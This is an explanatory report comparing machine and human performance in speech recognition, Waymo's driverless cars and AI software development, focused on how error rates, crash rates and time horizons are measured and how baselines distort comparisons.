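# Which AI capability gaps close quickly and which stay wide: speech recognition, autonomous driving and software development compared

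## What counts as a gap between machine and human performance?

A capability gap is the difference between a machine's results and people's results on the same task. Some machines are behind people and some are now ahead. AI has caught up quickly in some kinds of work and slowly in others. This report compares three fields: speech recognition, which turns spoken words into text; autonomous driving, in which a car travels on public roads with nobody at the wheel; and software development, in which AI models write, test and repair code.

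These fields are worth comparing because each has years of measurements of both human and machine performance. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) recounts how public speech tests moved from small vocabularies to newspaper text read aloud, then to broadcast news and telephone conversation. For driving, police crash reports on human drivers predate driverless cars. Software development has the shortest record, with results on a common scale only for models released since 2019. Each field also employs many people (typists and captioners, taxi and lorry drivers, programmers), so the size of the gap matters outside the laboratory.

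A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task as the machine. Parity is a machine result equal to that baseline under stated conditions. Most problems with these comparisons come from not stating who the people were or what the conditions were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report the number of people behind a baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the machine's. The same details would be useful in speech recognition, autonomous driving and software development.

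### The measures

Speech researchers use the word error rate (WER). It compares a transcript with a correct reference text and counts the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number missing, I the number added and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose a speaker says the ten words "please send the signed contract to our office by Friday", and the machine writes "please send a signed contract to office by Friday morning". It substituted "a" for "the", dropped "our" and added "morning". Three errors in ten words make a WER of 30%. The formula gives every word the same weight, so "unsigned" for "signed" would count the same as "a" for "the". Because nothing limits the number of added words, the rate can exceed 100%, as de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) point out in *Too Good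 to Be True*.

Driving performance is usually measured by the number of crashes of a given severity per million miles. The comparison is fair only if both sides count the same thing. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In the United States in 2022, police reports recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a driverless fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate can make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

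The measure for software is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon at any success rate q as the t at which p(t) = q, where p(t) is a model's chance of solving a task that takes a person time t.

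The time horizon also differs from the other measures because it has no human score for a machine to match. Word errors and crashes can be counted for both machines and people, whereas the time horizon rates machines by how long tasks take people. Of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded, and only those successful attempts were used to set the tasks' lengths.

### Points, ratios and years

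In an invented field, a machine gets 6% of items wrong and people get 4% wrong. The gap is two percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5, because the machine makes 1.5 times as many errors. It is also the time until parity, which is about eight years if the machine's error rate falls by a twentieth each year. All three measures are correct, but they can rank fields differently. The table adds two more invented fields.

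| Invented field | Machine errors | Human errors | Yearly fall in machine errors | Difference | Ratio | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 4% | 5% | 2 points | 1.5 | 7.9 |
| B | 30% | 24% | 20% | 6 points | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.3% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.2 points | 3 | 1.6 |

Field B has the widest gap in points, C the widest as a ratio and A the widest in years.

In real data too, the size of a gap can depend on whether it is measured by subtraction or division. Waymo's own data to June 2026 show 0.67 incidents with any reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo's lead is far larger for injuries of any kind when measured by subtraction (3.1 against 0.2), but far larger for serious ones when measured by division (roughly nineteen to one against less than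 six to one). Measuring miles per crash adds a further complication. In Waymo's example, one car goes 1 million miles between crashes where people go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where people go 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

Years are the most intuitive unit but the least reliable, because they depend on an assumed rate of progress. Measuring past progress in years is fairly safe. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent survey, gives dates for ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs. Programs took three years from the first attempt to reach twice the human error rate, two more to match the human rate, and another two to halve it. For one form of poker, the survey gives eighteen years from "better than average" to unbeatable. The lower stages are vague, however, because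 according to the survey, programmers tested their poker programs almost only against professionals.

Projecting the gap forwards is less certain. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, perhaps faster towards the end. At that rate, a model with a one-hour horizon would need three doublings, or about 1.7 years, to reach an eight-hour working day. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes this calculation for a working day, week, month and year, and labels the resulting dates an extrapolation. But equal multiples may not represent equal amounts of progress. When Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data, they found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are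 tenfold increases.

Another option is to score people at 0 and the first machine at −100, as Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* does. This puts different tests on one chart, but it makes today's gap depend on how bad the first machine was. A machine with a 6% error rate, against 4% for people, scores about −8 if the first machine's error rate was 30%, and −33 if it was 10%.

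### Which people, how much time, what conditions

Whether a machine appears to outperform humans often depends on which humans are chosen for the comparison. Xiong and colleagues, at Microsoft, added a standard set of telephone calls to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm, without comment, to measure how professionals ordinarily perform. On calls between friends and relatives, the professionals had an error rate of 11.3%. For IBM, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three hand-picked transcribers work on the same calls, with a fourth, senior transcriber checking their work. The best of the three reached 6.8%. IBM's machine had an error rate of 10.3%, better than Microsoft's transcribers but much worse than IBM's. The checking alone lowered one transcriber's error rate from 8.7% to 7.8%,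 so a pair of people is harder to beat than either person alone.

The spread is even wider in software. Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of real code repairs to outside contractors and to the people who maintained the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. A job that fills a contractor's eight-hour day might take a maintainer between about half an hour and an hour and a half, so a model that can do it could be credited with an "eight-hour" or a "half-hour" ability, depending on who was timed. The people METR timed were mostly like the contractors, skilled and with about five years' experience on average, but new to the problem. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) instead used the five fastest solvers of each mathematical puzzle as its baseline, which shortens the human times and therefore the machine's measured horizon.

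Waymo's baseline is everyone who drives in the areas it serves, including drunk and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for estimating how the crash rate would change if driverless cars replaced current traffic, but not for judging whether the machine drives as well as a careful person. To judge that, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that engineers can adjust the model's response time, which roughly amounts to choosing a percentile of human drivers. It is hard to derive a crash rate from this model, however, because no one knows how many miles real people drive unimpaired and attentive.

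The time allowed matters almost as much, and reports mention it less often. IBM's transcribers spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of audio and listened three or four times, whereas someone following a live conversation hears it once. *MentisOculi* (2026) places Google's Gemini 3 between people given five seconds to answer a visual puzzle and people given ten. With no time limit, the same people solved more than 60% of even the hardest puzzles. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) replayed a programming contest that had originally run for many days, on a problem with no known best answer. Coding agents (AI models that run and revise their own programs) improved quickly and then levelled off, while the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them, so which side was ahead depended on when the scores were compared. This was a single contest and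 the humans were its ten best, so the result doesn't show how agents compare with programmers in general.

The size of a gap also depends on the test conditions. De Oliveira and colleagues had 20 listeners transcribe short recordings, some clean and some noisy. On the clean recordings, the listeners got 95.1% of words right and QuartzNet, an older, compact speech model, got 94.6%. On the noisy ones, the listeners fell to 85.6% and QuartzNet to 58.2%. Noise alone had widened the gap from half a point to 27 points. Larger models in the same experiment beat the listeners on both kinds of recording. Scoring rules also affect the result. Leaving punctuation in the texts lowered QuartzNet's score by about ten points, because it never writes any.

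For cars, the gap also depends on where they drive. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a car with the same crash rate in both cities could be worse than people in Phoenix and better in San Francisco. Neither figure covers much driving in snow, since the cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any.

### Averages and rare failures

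An average score can hide the failures that matter most. A large share of failures comes from the "long tail" of many different rare situations. Each is too rare to appear in a small test, but a machine in daily use will regularly encounter some of them.

The human benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or about one every 4.8 million miles. If such crashes fall at random, a car exactly as safe as a human driver has about an 81% chance of completing a million miles without one. A car five times as dangerous still has a 35% chance. A clean record over a million miles is therefore weak evidence about serious crashes, though it may be good evidence about minor ones.

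In speech recognition, rare failures can dominate the average error rate. Whisper, a widely used speech model from OpenAI, occasionally gets stuck and repeats itself, and in tests by de Oliveira and colleagues this pushed its word error rate (WER) above 2,000% in the worst case. They capped each recording's error rate at 100% to keep such cases from distorting the averages. The cap is sensible for comparing audio systems, but a hospital choosing dictation software would want to know how often these failures occur.

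For software, the difference between the 50% and 80% horizons shows how fast ability shrinks as the required reliability rises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The measurements therefore stop at about the level of reliability that an employer would ask of a person.

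### Three thresholds that people confuse

"As good as a human" can mean three things. The first is parity on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Microsoft claimed this for telephone speech in 2016, after comparing its system with its own professional transcribers on two sets of calls.

Parity in ordinary use is harder to reach and much harder to measure. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of a professional's daily work. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, partly remembered conversations and results that no program can grade. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Driving is unusual because its main figures come from trips with paying passengers on public streets, not from a test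 set. These figures describe ordinary use, but only inside the operating area, meaning the places, roads, weather and hours in which the car may drive itself.

The last threshold, which later sections call break-even reliability, is performance good enough to remove the human. It has no fixed relation to the other two, because it depends on how serious an error is, what the person costs and who can catch the mistake. Automatic captions on a home video can be far worse than a professional's and still be good enough, since nobody was going to pay a professional. A driverless car can be better than the average driver and still not be good enough to drive alone. Waymo uses crash statistics to show whether its cars have fewer crashes than people, but it decides whether a version is safe enough to drive alone from a separate body of evidence assembled before release. A coding agent fails half the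 time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so a person can leave such work to it only where it is easy to tell a good result from a bad one.

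## Has speech recognition caught up with human listeners?

For clear English from one speaker close to the microphone, the best speech recognition programs now make about as many errors as people do, and in some tests fewer. The gap is much wider when several people talk at once, when the speaker is a child or has an unfamiliar accent, and in languages with little recorded speech to train on. The size of the gap is often unknown because, for most of these conditions, nobody has tested people on the same recordings.

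### From 43% errors to the parity claims

In the 1990s, machines were far behind human listeners on all kinds of speech. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared the lowest published machine error rates with the lowest human ones on six collections of speech. The table shows five of his comparisons.

| Material | Machine errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of spoken digits | 0.72% | 0.009% |
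| Read queries to a naval database | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Read business news, with car noise | 12.8% | about 1% |
| Read business news, cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 43% | 4% |

These figures understate the error rates of both humans and machines. Some experimenters corrected their listeners' spelling or took a majority vote of three listeners, and either step could halve the human error rate. The machine column shows the best recogniser's result on each collection, and no single program could have produced all five results.

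Lippmann's review also helps explain why machines were so far behind. In one experiment, people held a telephone conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. A recogniser got 52.6% of words wrong in the conversation and 28.8% in the reading, so casual speech alone nearly doubled its errors. Machines were also poor at identifying sounds without context. People missed only 2% of random words placed in a meaningless sentence, while a recogniser with a 1,000-word vocabulary and no grammar to narrow its choices missed 17%, although on different recordings. Lippmann concluded that machines relied on context to compensate for poor recognition of sounds.

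Switchboard, a collection of calls in which strangers discuss a set topic, became the standard test. Saon and colleagues report that error rates on it fell from 14% to 8.0%, then 6.6% and 5.8%, within a few years. Microsoft achieved the 5.8%, which Xiong and colleagues compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers when they announced human parity in 2016. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, their system's error rate was 11.0% and the transcribers' was 11.3%. They had measured the human rate themselves because they could trace the commonly cited 4% only to a "personal communication".

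Microsoft's transcribers did not know they were being tested. One person typed each transcript from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected it. Like the machine, they heard short fragments of one side of a call, which kept the two voices apart but hid what the other person had just said. Xiong and colleagues also cite error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% when several people transcribed similar calls with extreme care, and 9.6% when they worked quickly. The Microsoft transcribers' error rate of 5.9% falls between the two, about where one would expect for routine paid work.

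*Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that IBM's three transcribers, by contrast, knew they were in an experiment. After a senior colleague checked their work, their word error rates on Switchboard were 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6%, all better than the 5.9% of Microsoft's transcribers. IBM took the best score as its human baseline, and its own system did slightly worse, at 5.5%. On CallHome the human error rates were much further apart, at 6.8% for IBM and 11.3% for Microsoft. Saon and colleagues attributed this mainly to Microsoft's transcribers leaving out more words.

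Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the standard training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. A recogniser could therefore learn the voices it would later be tested on, which favoured the machine on the test where the claim of parity was strongest. Recognisers had no such advantage on CallHome, since the training data contained few calls between friends, and IBM's system remained far behind IBM's transcribers on that test.

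In 2017 Microsoft announced that its system had reached an error rate of 5.1%, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber. The same announcement listed what remained unsolved: noisy rooms with distant microphones, accented speech, and speaking styles and languages with little training data. The journal version of the 2016 paper, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, was also more cautious. It kept the same error rates but changed "Achieving" in the title to "Toward", and its abstract described the human baseline as "commercial bulk transcription". It concluded that recognisers were approximating human parity "given sufficient matched training data".

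### Errors in the answer key

The disputed figures of 5.9% and 5.1% differ by less than one word in a hundred. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, found that the official reference transcripts distorted scores by more than that. They had a linguist relisten to the calls and correct the transcripts. Most of the corrections restored contractions, because the official software had expanded every one into two words, such as "I'm" into "I am". The corrected transcripts alone cut the measured error rate of a later IBM research system from 4.39% to 2.72%. Further changes to the scoring brought it to 2.3%.

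Faria and colleagues also sent the calls to commercial transcription services. The two best human services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, about twice that of the research system. This is better evidence than the 2016 claim because the comparison, if anything, favoured the people: the linguist correcting the references could consult the human transcripts but not the machine ones. But the research system had the advantage of receiving the calls already cut into utterances, and most of the speakers were in its training data.

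Ordinary commercial recognisers had to process whole calls, and their error rates ranged from 4.5% to 9.7%, so the best matched the human services. People and machines still made different kinds of mistake. At least 97% of the words in every human transcript were correct, compared with 96.4% for the best commercial recogniser. Most human errors were omissions, often of stutters and repetitions that a reader would not miss.

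*Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, found that the most frequent errors of people and machines largely overlapped. The one clear exception was that the recogniser confused "uh" with "uh-huh". People rarely make this mistake, probably because speakers use "uh" to keep their turn and "uh-huh" to invite the other person to go on.

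### Two tests from 2026 with opposite results

The strongest recent evidence for machines comes from the listening experiment described in the previous section, which de Oliveira and colleagues ran at the University of Hamburg. They took 30 recordings of people reading English sentences, averaging about 11 seconds, and mixed in background noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with that of the noise, ranged from −2.5 decibels, where the noise is stronger than the speech, to 10 decibels, where the speech has ten times the power of the noise.

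Each of the 20 listeners transcribed three clean recordings, three noisy ones and fifteen that noise-removal software had processed. They could pause and replay as often as they liked. On the noisy recordings, they got 85.6% of words right, compared with 95.0% for Nvidia's speech recogniser Parakeet TDT v2 and 94.1% for OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 Turbo.

The noise-removal software lowered accuracy for both people and the best recognisers. People's accuracy fell to between 69.0% and 81.2%, depending on the program, and Parakeet's to between 73.4% and 89.8%. Both large recognisers stayed ahead of people throughout. De Oliveira and colleagues write that Whisper and Parakeet outperformed people in all settings, but among the Whisper models, their results show this only for the larger ones. The small Whisper Base model got 85.4% of words right on the noisy recordings, no better than the listeners.

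Only 20 people took part, and they produced 60 transcripts of noisy recordings, three each. The listeners were not professional transcribers. De Oliveira and colleagues say they came from "diverse backgrounds" but do not report how many spoke English as a first language. The speakers were reading aloud, which is easier for a machine to transcribe than conversation. The sentences were also mostly unrelated, so listeners could not use the topic to guess a word they had missed.

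A study of American religious radio found the opposite. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts*, Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues (2026) transcribed about 172,000 hours of broadcasts by machine for the Pew Research Center. To check the quality, they had people transcribe 600 clips, each a little under a minute long, and had a second person independently transcribe 100 of them. The machine transcripts differed from the human ones by 5.14%, twice the 2.57% difference between the two human versions.

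Bestvater and colleagues used Whisper Large v3 Turbo, the same model that had easily outperformed the Hamburg listeners. The opposite results of the two studies must therefore come from differences in the people, the recordings or the scoring.

Noise explains only part of the difference between the Pew and Hamburg results. Most of the radio clips were clear, which helps human listeners. But the Hamburg listeners also made more errors than the same recogniser on clean recordings, 4.9% against 1.9%. The two groups of people differed more. Pew's transcribers disagreed on 2.57% of words in live radio, including phone-ins, while the Hamburg listeners got 4.9% wrong in clean studio recordings. Pew's transcribers also had longer clips with a connected topic, which helps with names and half-heard words.

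The two studies also scored mistakes differently. The Hamburg study checked transcripts against the script the speaker had read. Pew had no script, so it treated one person's transcript as correct, and any mistake in that transcript could count against the machine. If Pew's transcribers made equally many mistakes and never the same ones, each person's mistakes would account for about 1.3 points of the 2.57%. Subtracting 1.3 points from the machine's 5.14% leaves about 3.9%, which is three times the human rate. But the true human rate may be higher than 1.3%, because the comparison misses words that both people misheard in the same way. The machine's score also covers 599 clips, while the human score covers only 100.

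Both results can be right, because Whisper is better than a casual listener at unconnected sentences in noise and worse than a careful transcriber at ordinary broadcasts. Older experiments suggest that the choice of listeners matters even in noise. Lippmann's listeners made about 1% errors in car noise at 10 decibels, and he cites other studies with error rates below 2% at 0 to 10 decibels. A recogniser with 5% errors would do worse than those listeners. The recordings differ too much for a direct comparison, since car noise is steady and business news is predictable. Still, between 1997 and 2026 the human error rate for noisy speech rose by 13 points while the machine rate fell by 8. People have presumably not become worse at listening, so the choice of listeners probably explains part of the rise.

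The kind of interference matters too. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) used recordings that had passed through digital radio systems, which corrupted part of the signal. People did better than Google's recogniser in every condition and better than Whisper in most. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that large recognisers cope with background noise because their training data included plenty of it, and do worse on processed speech because the data included little. Damaged radio speech is probably just as rare in that data, which may explain why people did better.

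### What the leaderboard measures

Most developers now compare their recognisers on Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition). It ranks systems by their average word error rate over several collections of recordings, including audiobooks, company earnings calls, meetings and speeches in the European Parliament. The leaderboard covered 86 systems as of 27 March 2026, according to the updated version of *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Cohere's Transcribe had the lowest average on English clips of up to 30 seconds, at 5.42%, and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest on longer English recordings, at 7.32%. gmagazine, a minor website, reports that an IBM model reached 5.33% on short clips about five weeks after Cohere's and that two other models have since scored lower, but these scores are unconfirmed.

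The leaderboard has no human baseline, so its averages cannot show whether recognisers match human listeners, but they do indicate how much a recogniser's error rate depends on the material. The table gives Whisper Large v3 Turbo's results on the tests described so far.

| Test | Whisper Large v3 Turbo, WER | People, WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean read sentences (de Oliveira and colleagues) | 1.9% | 4.9% |
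| The same kind of sentences in noise | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Religious radio (Bestvater and colleagues) | 5.14% | 2.57% |
| Leaderboard, short English clips | 7.83% | no baseline |
| Leaderboard, long English recordings | 11.0% | no baseline |

The scoring rules are not identical, so small differences between the rows mean little. But a buyer who expected a 2% error rate from this recogniser could easily get 11%.

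The leaderboard's error rates are not directly comparable between languages, because the types of recording differ. The best average for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese is 2.67%, about half the best English figure. The recordings in those five languages are of people reading aloud, while the English ones include meetings and interviews.

The ranking of the top models may also be unreliable. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) examined passages of the European Parliament recordings where the official transcript seems to differ from what the speaker said. A model that transcribes the audio accurately should disagree with the transcript there. The six models with the lowest error rates on this collection (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced the official version in 18% to 30% of cases, while every model with an error rate of 6.5% or more did so in 10% or fewer.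 In another test, most models changed the spacing of certain old-fashioned words to match the collection a recording came from. These models have partly learned the quirks of the test collections, which will not help them transcribe a user's own recordings.

### Several voices and distant microphones

Microsoft's 2017 list of unsolved conditions is still a good guide to where machines do badly. Noisy rooms with distant microphones were first on the list. Research teams compete on this problem in the CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 challenges, which use conversations recorded by microphones across a room.

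A simpler experiment isolates the effect of distance and competing voices. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on audiobook sentences played through a loudspeaker and recorded from across a room. With several other people talking in the background, the systems' error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because they left words out. Good recognisers have error rates of 2% to 3% on clean audiobook recordings. Google's Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips, so much of its poor score came from failing to answer in time rather than from mishearing. Its error rate on the other 33 clips was 40.3%.

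When the background noise in a telephone call or meeting is other people's speech, a recogniser must also work out whose words to write down. Across nine sets of such recordings, *The Voice on the Line* (2026) found an average error rate of 46.76% when the recogniser received unprocessed sound. Ordinary noise removal lowered this only to about 38%, because a second voice is not ordinary noise and much of it gets through. The study's own software, which locks on to the caller's voice, cut the rate to 14.77%. But on clean calls with nobody else talking, its error rate was 5.58%, compared with 2.92% for a competing product.

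None of these tests has a human score, but *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) offers a partial comparison. It reports that when two people speak at once in recordings of children's everyday surroundings, the recogniser often writes down only the louder one, while human transcribers usually get both right. This suggests that people are well ahead at transcribing overlapping speech, though it gives no figure for the gap.

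### Accents, dialects and smaller languages

Accents can raise error rates as much as noise does. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) recorded 57 speakers and tested several freely available recognisers on the recordings. The strongest, including a large Whisper model, had error rates of about 38%, while small models reached 46% and 55%. The same large models have error rates of 2% to 3% on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. The two collections differ in more than accent, so the whole increase can't be attributed to it.

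The Nepali recordings have no human baseline, and any baseline would depend heavily on who transcribed them. In a study that Lippmann cites, British and American listeners had an error rate of 2.6% on read English news, while Dutch listeners had 7.4% on the same sentences. Listeners from Kathmandu and Chicago would probably differ at least as much on Nepali-accented English.

African American English raises the same difficulty. The leaderboard's long recordings include 159 hours of interviews from CORAAL, a collection of African American speech. Srivastav and colleagues report only one average across CORAAL, earnings calls and lectures, so a system could have a low average error rate and still do badly for these speakers.

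Error rates remain high for Arabic because its regional varieties differ greatly. *Sada-ASR* (2026) reports an average error rate of 17.17% for its own system across six public test sets, measured in October 2026. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, which led the leaderboard on long English recordings with 7.32%, scored 24.54% on Arabic. The ranking is approximate because the Arabic leaderboard's scoring rules changed in July and older entries were not re-scored. But the best result is several times the error rate of good recognisers on German or Spanish read aloud.

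Sometimes a recogniser does badly because it was not trained on the language. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal Instruct has an error rate of 6.02% on the leaderboard's short English clips. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026), its error rate was 56.31%, largely because it does not cover all the languages tested. The rate was 6.45% for Scribe v2, which covers more than 90 languages, and 19.34% for Whisper Large v3. For the languages of Spain and Portugal, much of the gap disappears once a developer with enough data includes them.

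*Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tested speech recognisers on young people's conversations about health in three Ghanaian languages. Models built for each language had word error rates of 56.4% in Dagbani, 62.2% in Twi and 64.0% in Ewe. Google's general-purpose Gemma models did far worse. Gemma 4's error rate was above 90%, and Gemma 3n's was above 100% because it added so many words that nobody had said.

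The character error rates are less bleak. The models built for each language got only about 20% of characters wrong, so many of the words they got wrong were close to the right ones, and a Twi speaker could probably follow much of the Twi transcript. The errors would cause more trouble in a search engine or a medical record system. Each score is based on just 50 recordings, and the study gives no human error rate for comparison.

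### Children and people with impaired speech

Children have higher voices and less settled pronunciation than adults, and they make more false starts. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) found word error rates as high as 70.4% for Dutch children. Newer systems do better on other recordings. In *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), which tests child and elderly speech in English and Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.1 ASR Flash had error rates of about 10% to 18%, depending on the age group and language. That benchmark excludes largely unintelligible recordings, so speech in a classroom or playground would be harder to transcribe. Neither study compares speech recognition systems with human listeners.

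The Dutch researchers found a way to use recognisers that fail most of the time. The children were reading from a prompt, so the researchers compared the machine's transcript with the prompt and kept the recordings where the two matched. This gave them correct transcripts for 640 of 1,550 recordings and wrong ones for 11. People then had to transcribe only the remaining 58%. The method works only when the researchers know in advance what the speaker was meant to say.

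Impaired speech is one of the few difficult conditions with a human baseline. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser trained for one Czech speaker, who has a condition that weakens the speech muscles and breathes through an opening in the windpipe. The researchers also played short recordings to people and measured character errors. Listeners who did not know the speaker had an error rate of 118%, meaning they understood practically nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best reached 42%, significantly better than the trained recogniser.

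That assistant already knew much of what the speaker was likely to say and was used to listening without seeing the speaker's face. Human listeners' error rates for this one speaker ranged from 42% to 118%. A machine that doesn't help a close carer could still be the only way for a stranger to understand any of what the speaker says.

### Invented text

Recognisers also sometimes write fluent words that nobody said, which researchers call hallucination. People rarely make this kind of mistake, and counting errors misses it. A recogniser can produce a whole sentence from background noise, or repeat one phrase over and over.

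The cause lies in how recognisers such as Whisper work. One part of the model turns the sound into numbers, and another writes the transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the sound and the text so far. The writing part has learned from a large amount of text what English usually looks like. This helps it choose between "two" and "too" when the sound is clear, but as the sound gets worse, its predictions depend more on those language patterns and less on the recording. *Enabling automatic transcription* notes that people also rely more on expectation when they cannot hear well, and that recognisers tidy up grammar and add or drop small words to fit their predictions.

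QuartzNet, the compact recogniser from the Hamburg experiment, has no such component for writing text. It is much worse than people in noise, and its errors tend to be single words. De Oliveira and colleagues found that, at the highest noise levels, Whisper models left out the fewest words of all the recognisers and added the most. Whisper's knowledge of language therefore helps it beat people in noise but also leads it to add words that nobody said. Lippmann complained in 1997 that machines used context to make up for poor recognition of sounds. That is still true in part, although their recognition of sounds is now much better.

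In the benchmark study mentioned earlier, testers masked spoken numbers in LibriSpeech recordings, and the top models still produced the number given in the official transcript about 40% of the time. Some of these matches may come from memorization of the test, since the figures were slightly lower on new recordings that the models could not have seen. Most seem to be guesses from the surrounding words. A correct guess lowers the error rate, so a model can score better by writing down a number that was inaudible. Such guessing would be dangerous when transcribing a prescription or a bank transfer.

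As the previous section explained, a few runaway transcripts can distort Whisper's average error rate, but the average does not show how often Whisper invents text. De Oliveira and colleagues do not report that rate, which would depend on how much silence and noise the recordings contain.

People who cannot make out a word usually leave it out or say so. The Hamburg listeners had a tag for speech they could not understand, and missing words made up most of the shortfall in the human transcripts that Faria and colleagues bought. A reader can see a gap or a tag and go back to that point in the recording. An invented sentence looks like the rest of the transcript, so someone has to replay the whole recording to find it.

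## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless taxis are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same American cities, and an outside study using a different method reached a similar result. Their death rate also appears lower, but the record is still too short to be conclusive. No other operator publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate, so the evidence so far covers only Waymo.

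### How Waymo builds the comparison

The raw number of crashes is a poor measure of safety. The Los Angeles Times, in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), reports that Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. But Waymo had also put many more cars on the road, and most of the crashes were minor.

Data on Waymo's crashes come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which has required companies to report crashes involving their automated cars since 2021. Until June 2025 the rule covered any physical contact, so scraping the car's underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash. Human drivers rarely report anything so minor. Waymo therefore compares only crashes that caused any injury, caused a serious injury or death, or set off an airbag. It counts them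 regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers by dividing crashes in state police records by official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them for a comparison. It then makes two adjustments.

One correction accounts for crashes that people don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so 68 crashes in police records represent about 100 on the road. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to include the unreported crashes. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers.

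The other adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is three. If a taxi fleet does three quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is five, the rate people would have if they drove the same mix of streets. Waymo does this calculation for small map squares. It can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night, because the official mileage figures are yearly averages.

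By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Over that distance, they had the rate given earlier of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent. These are Waymo's own figures. Outsiders can check the crashes against the federal reports, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

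The 95% reduction means about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Three is a small number, but luck can't explain a gap that wide. Even if Waymo's cars had been lucky and a fleet with the same abilities would typically have had nine such crashes, the reduction would still be about 85%.

Waymo's safety advantage is largest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. The advantage is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

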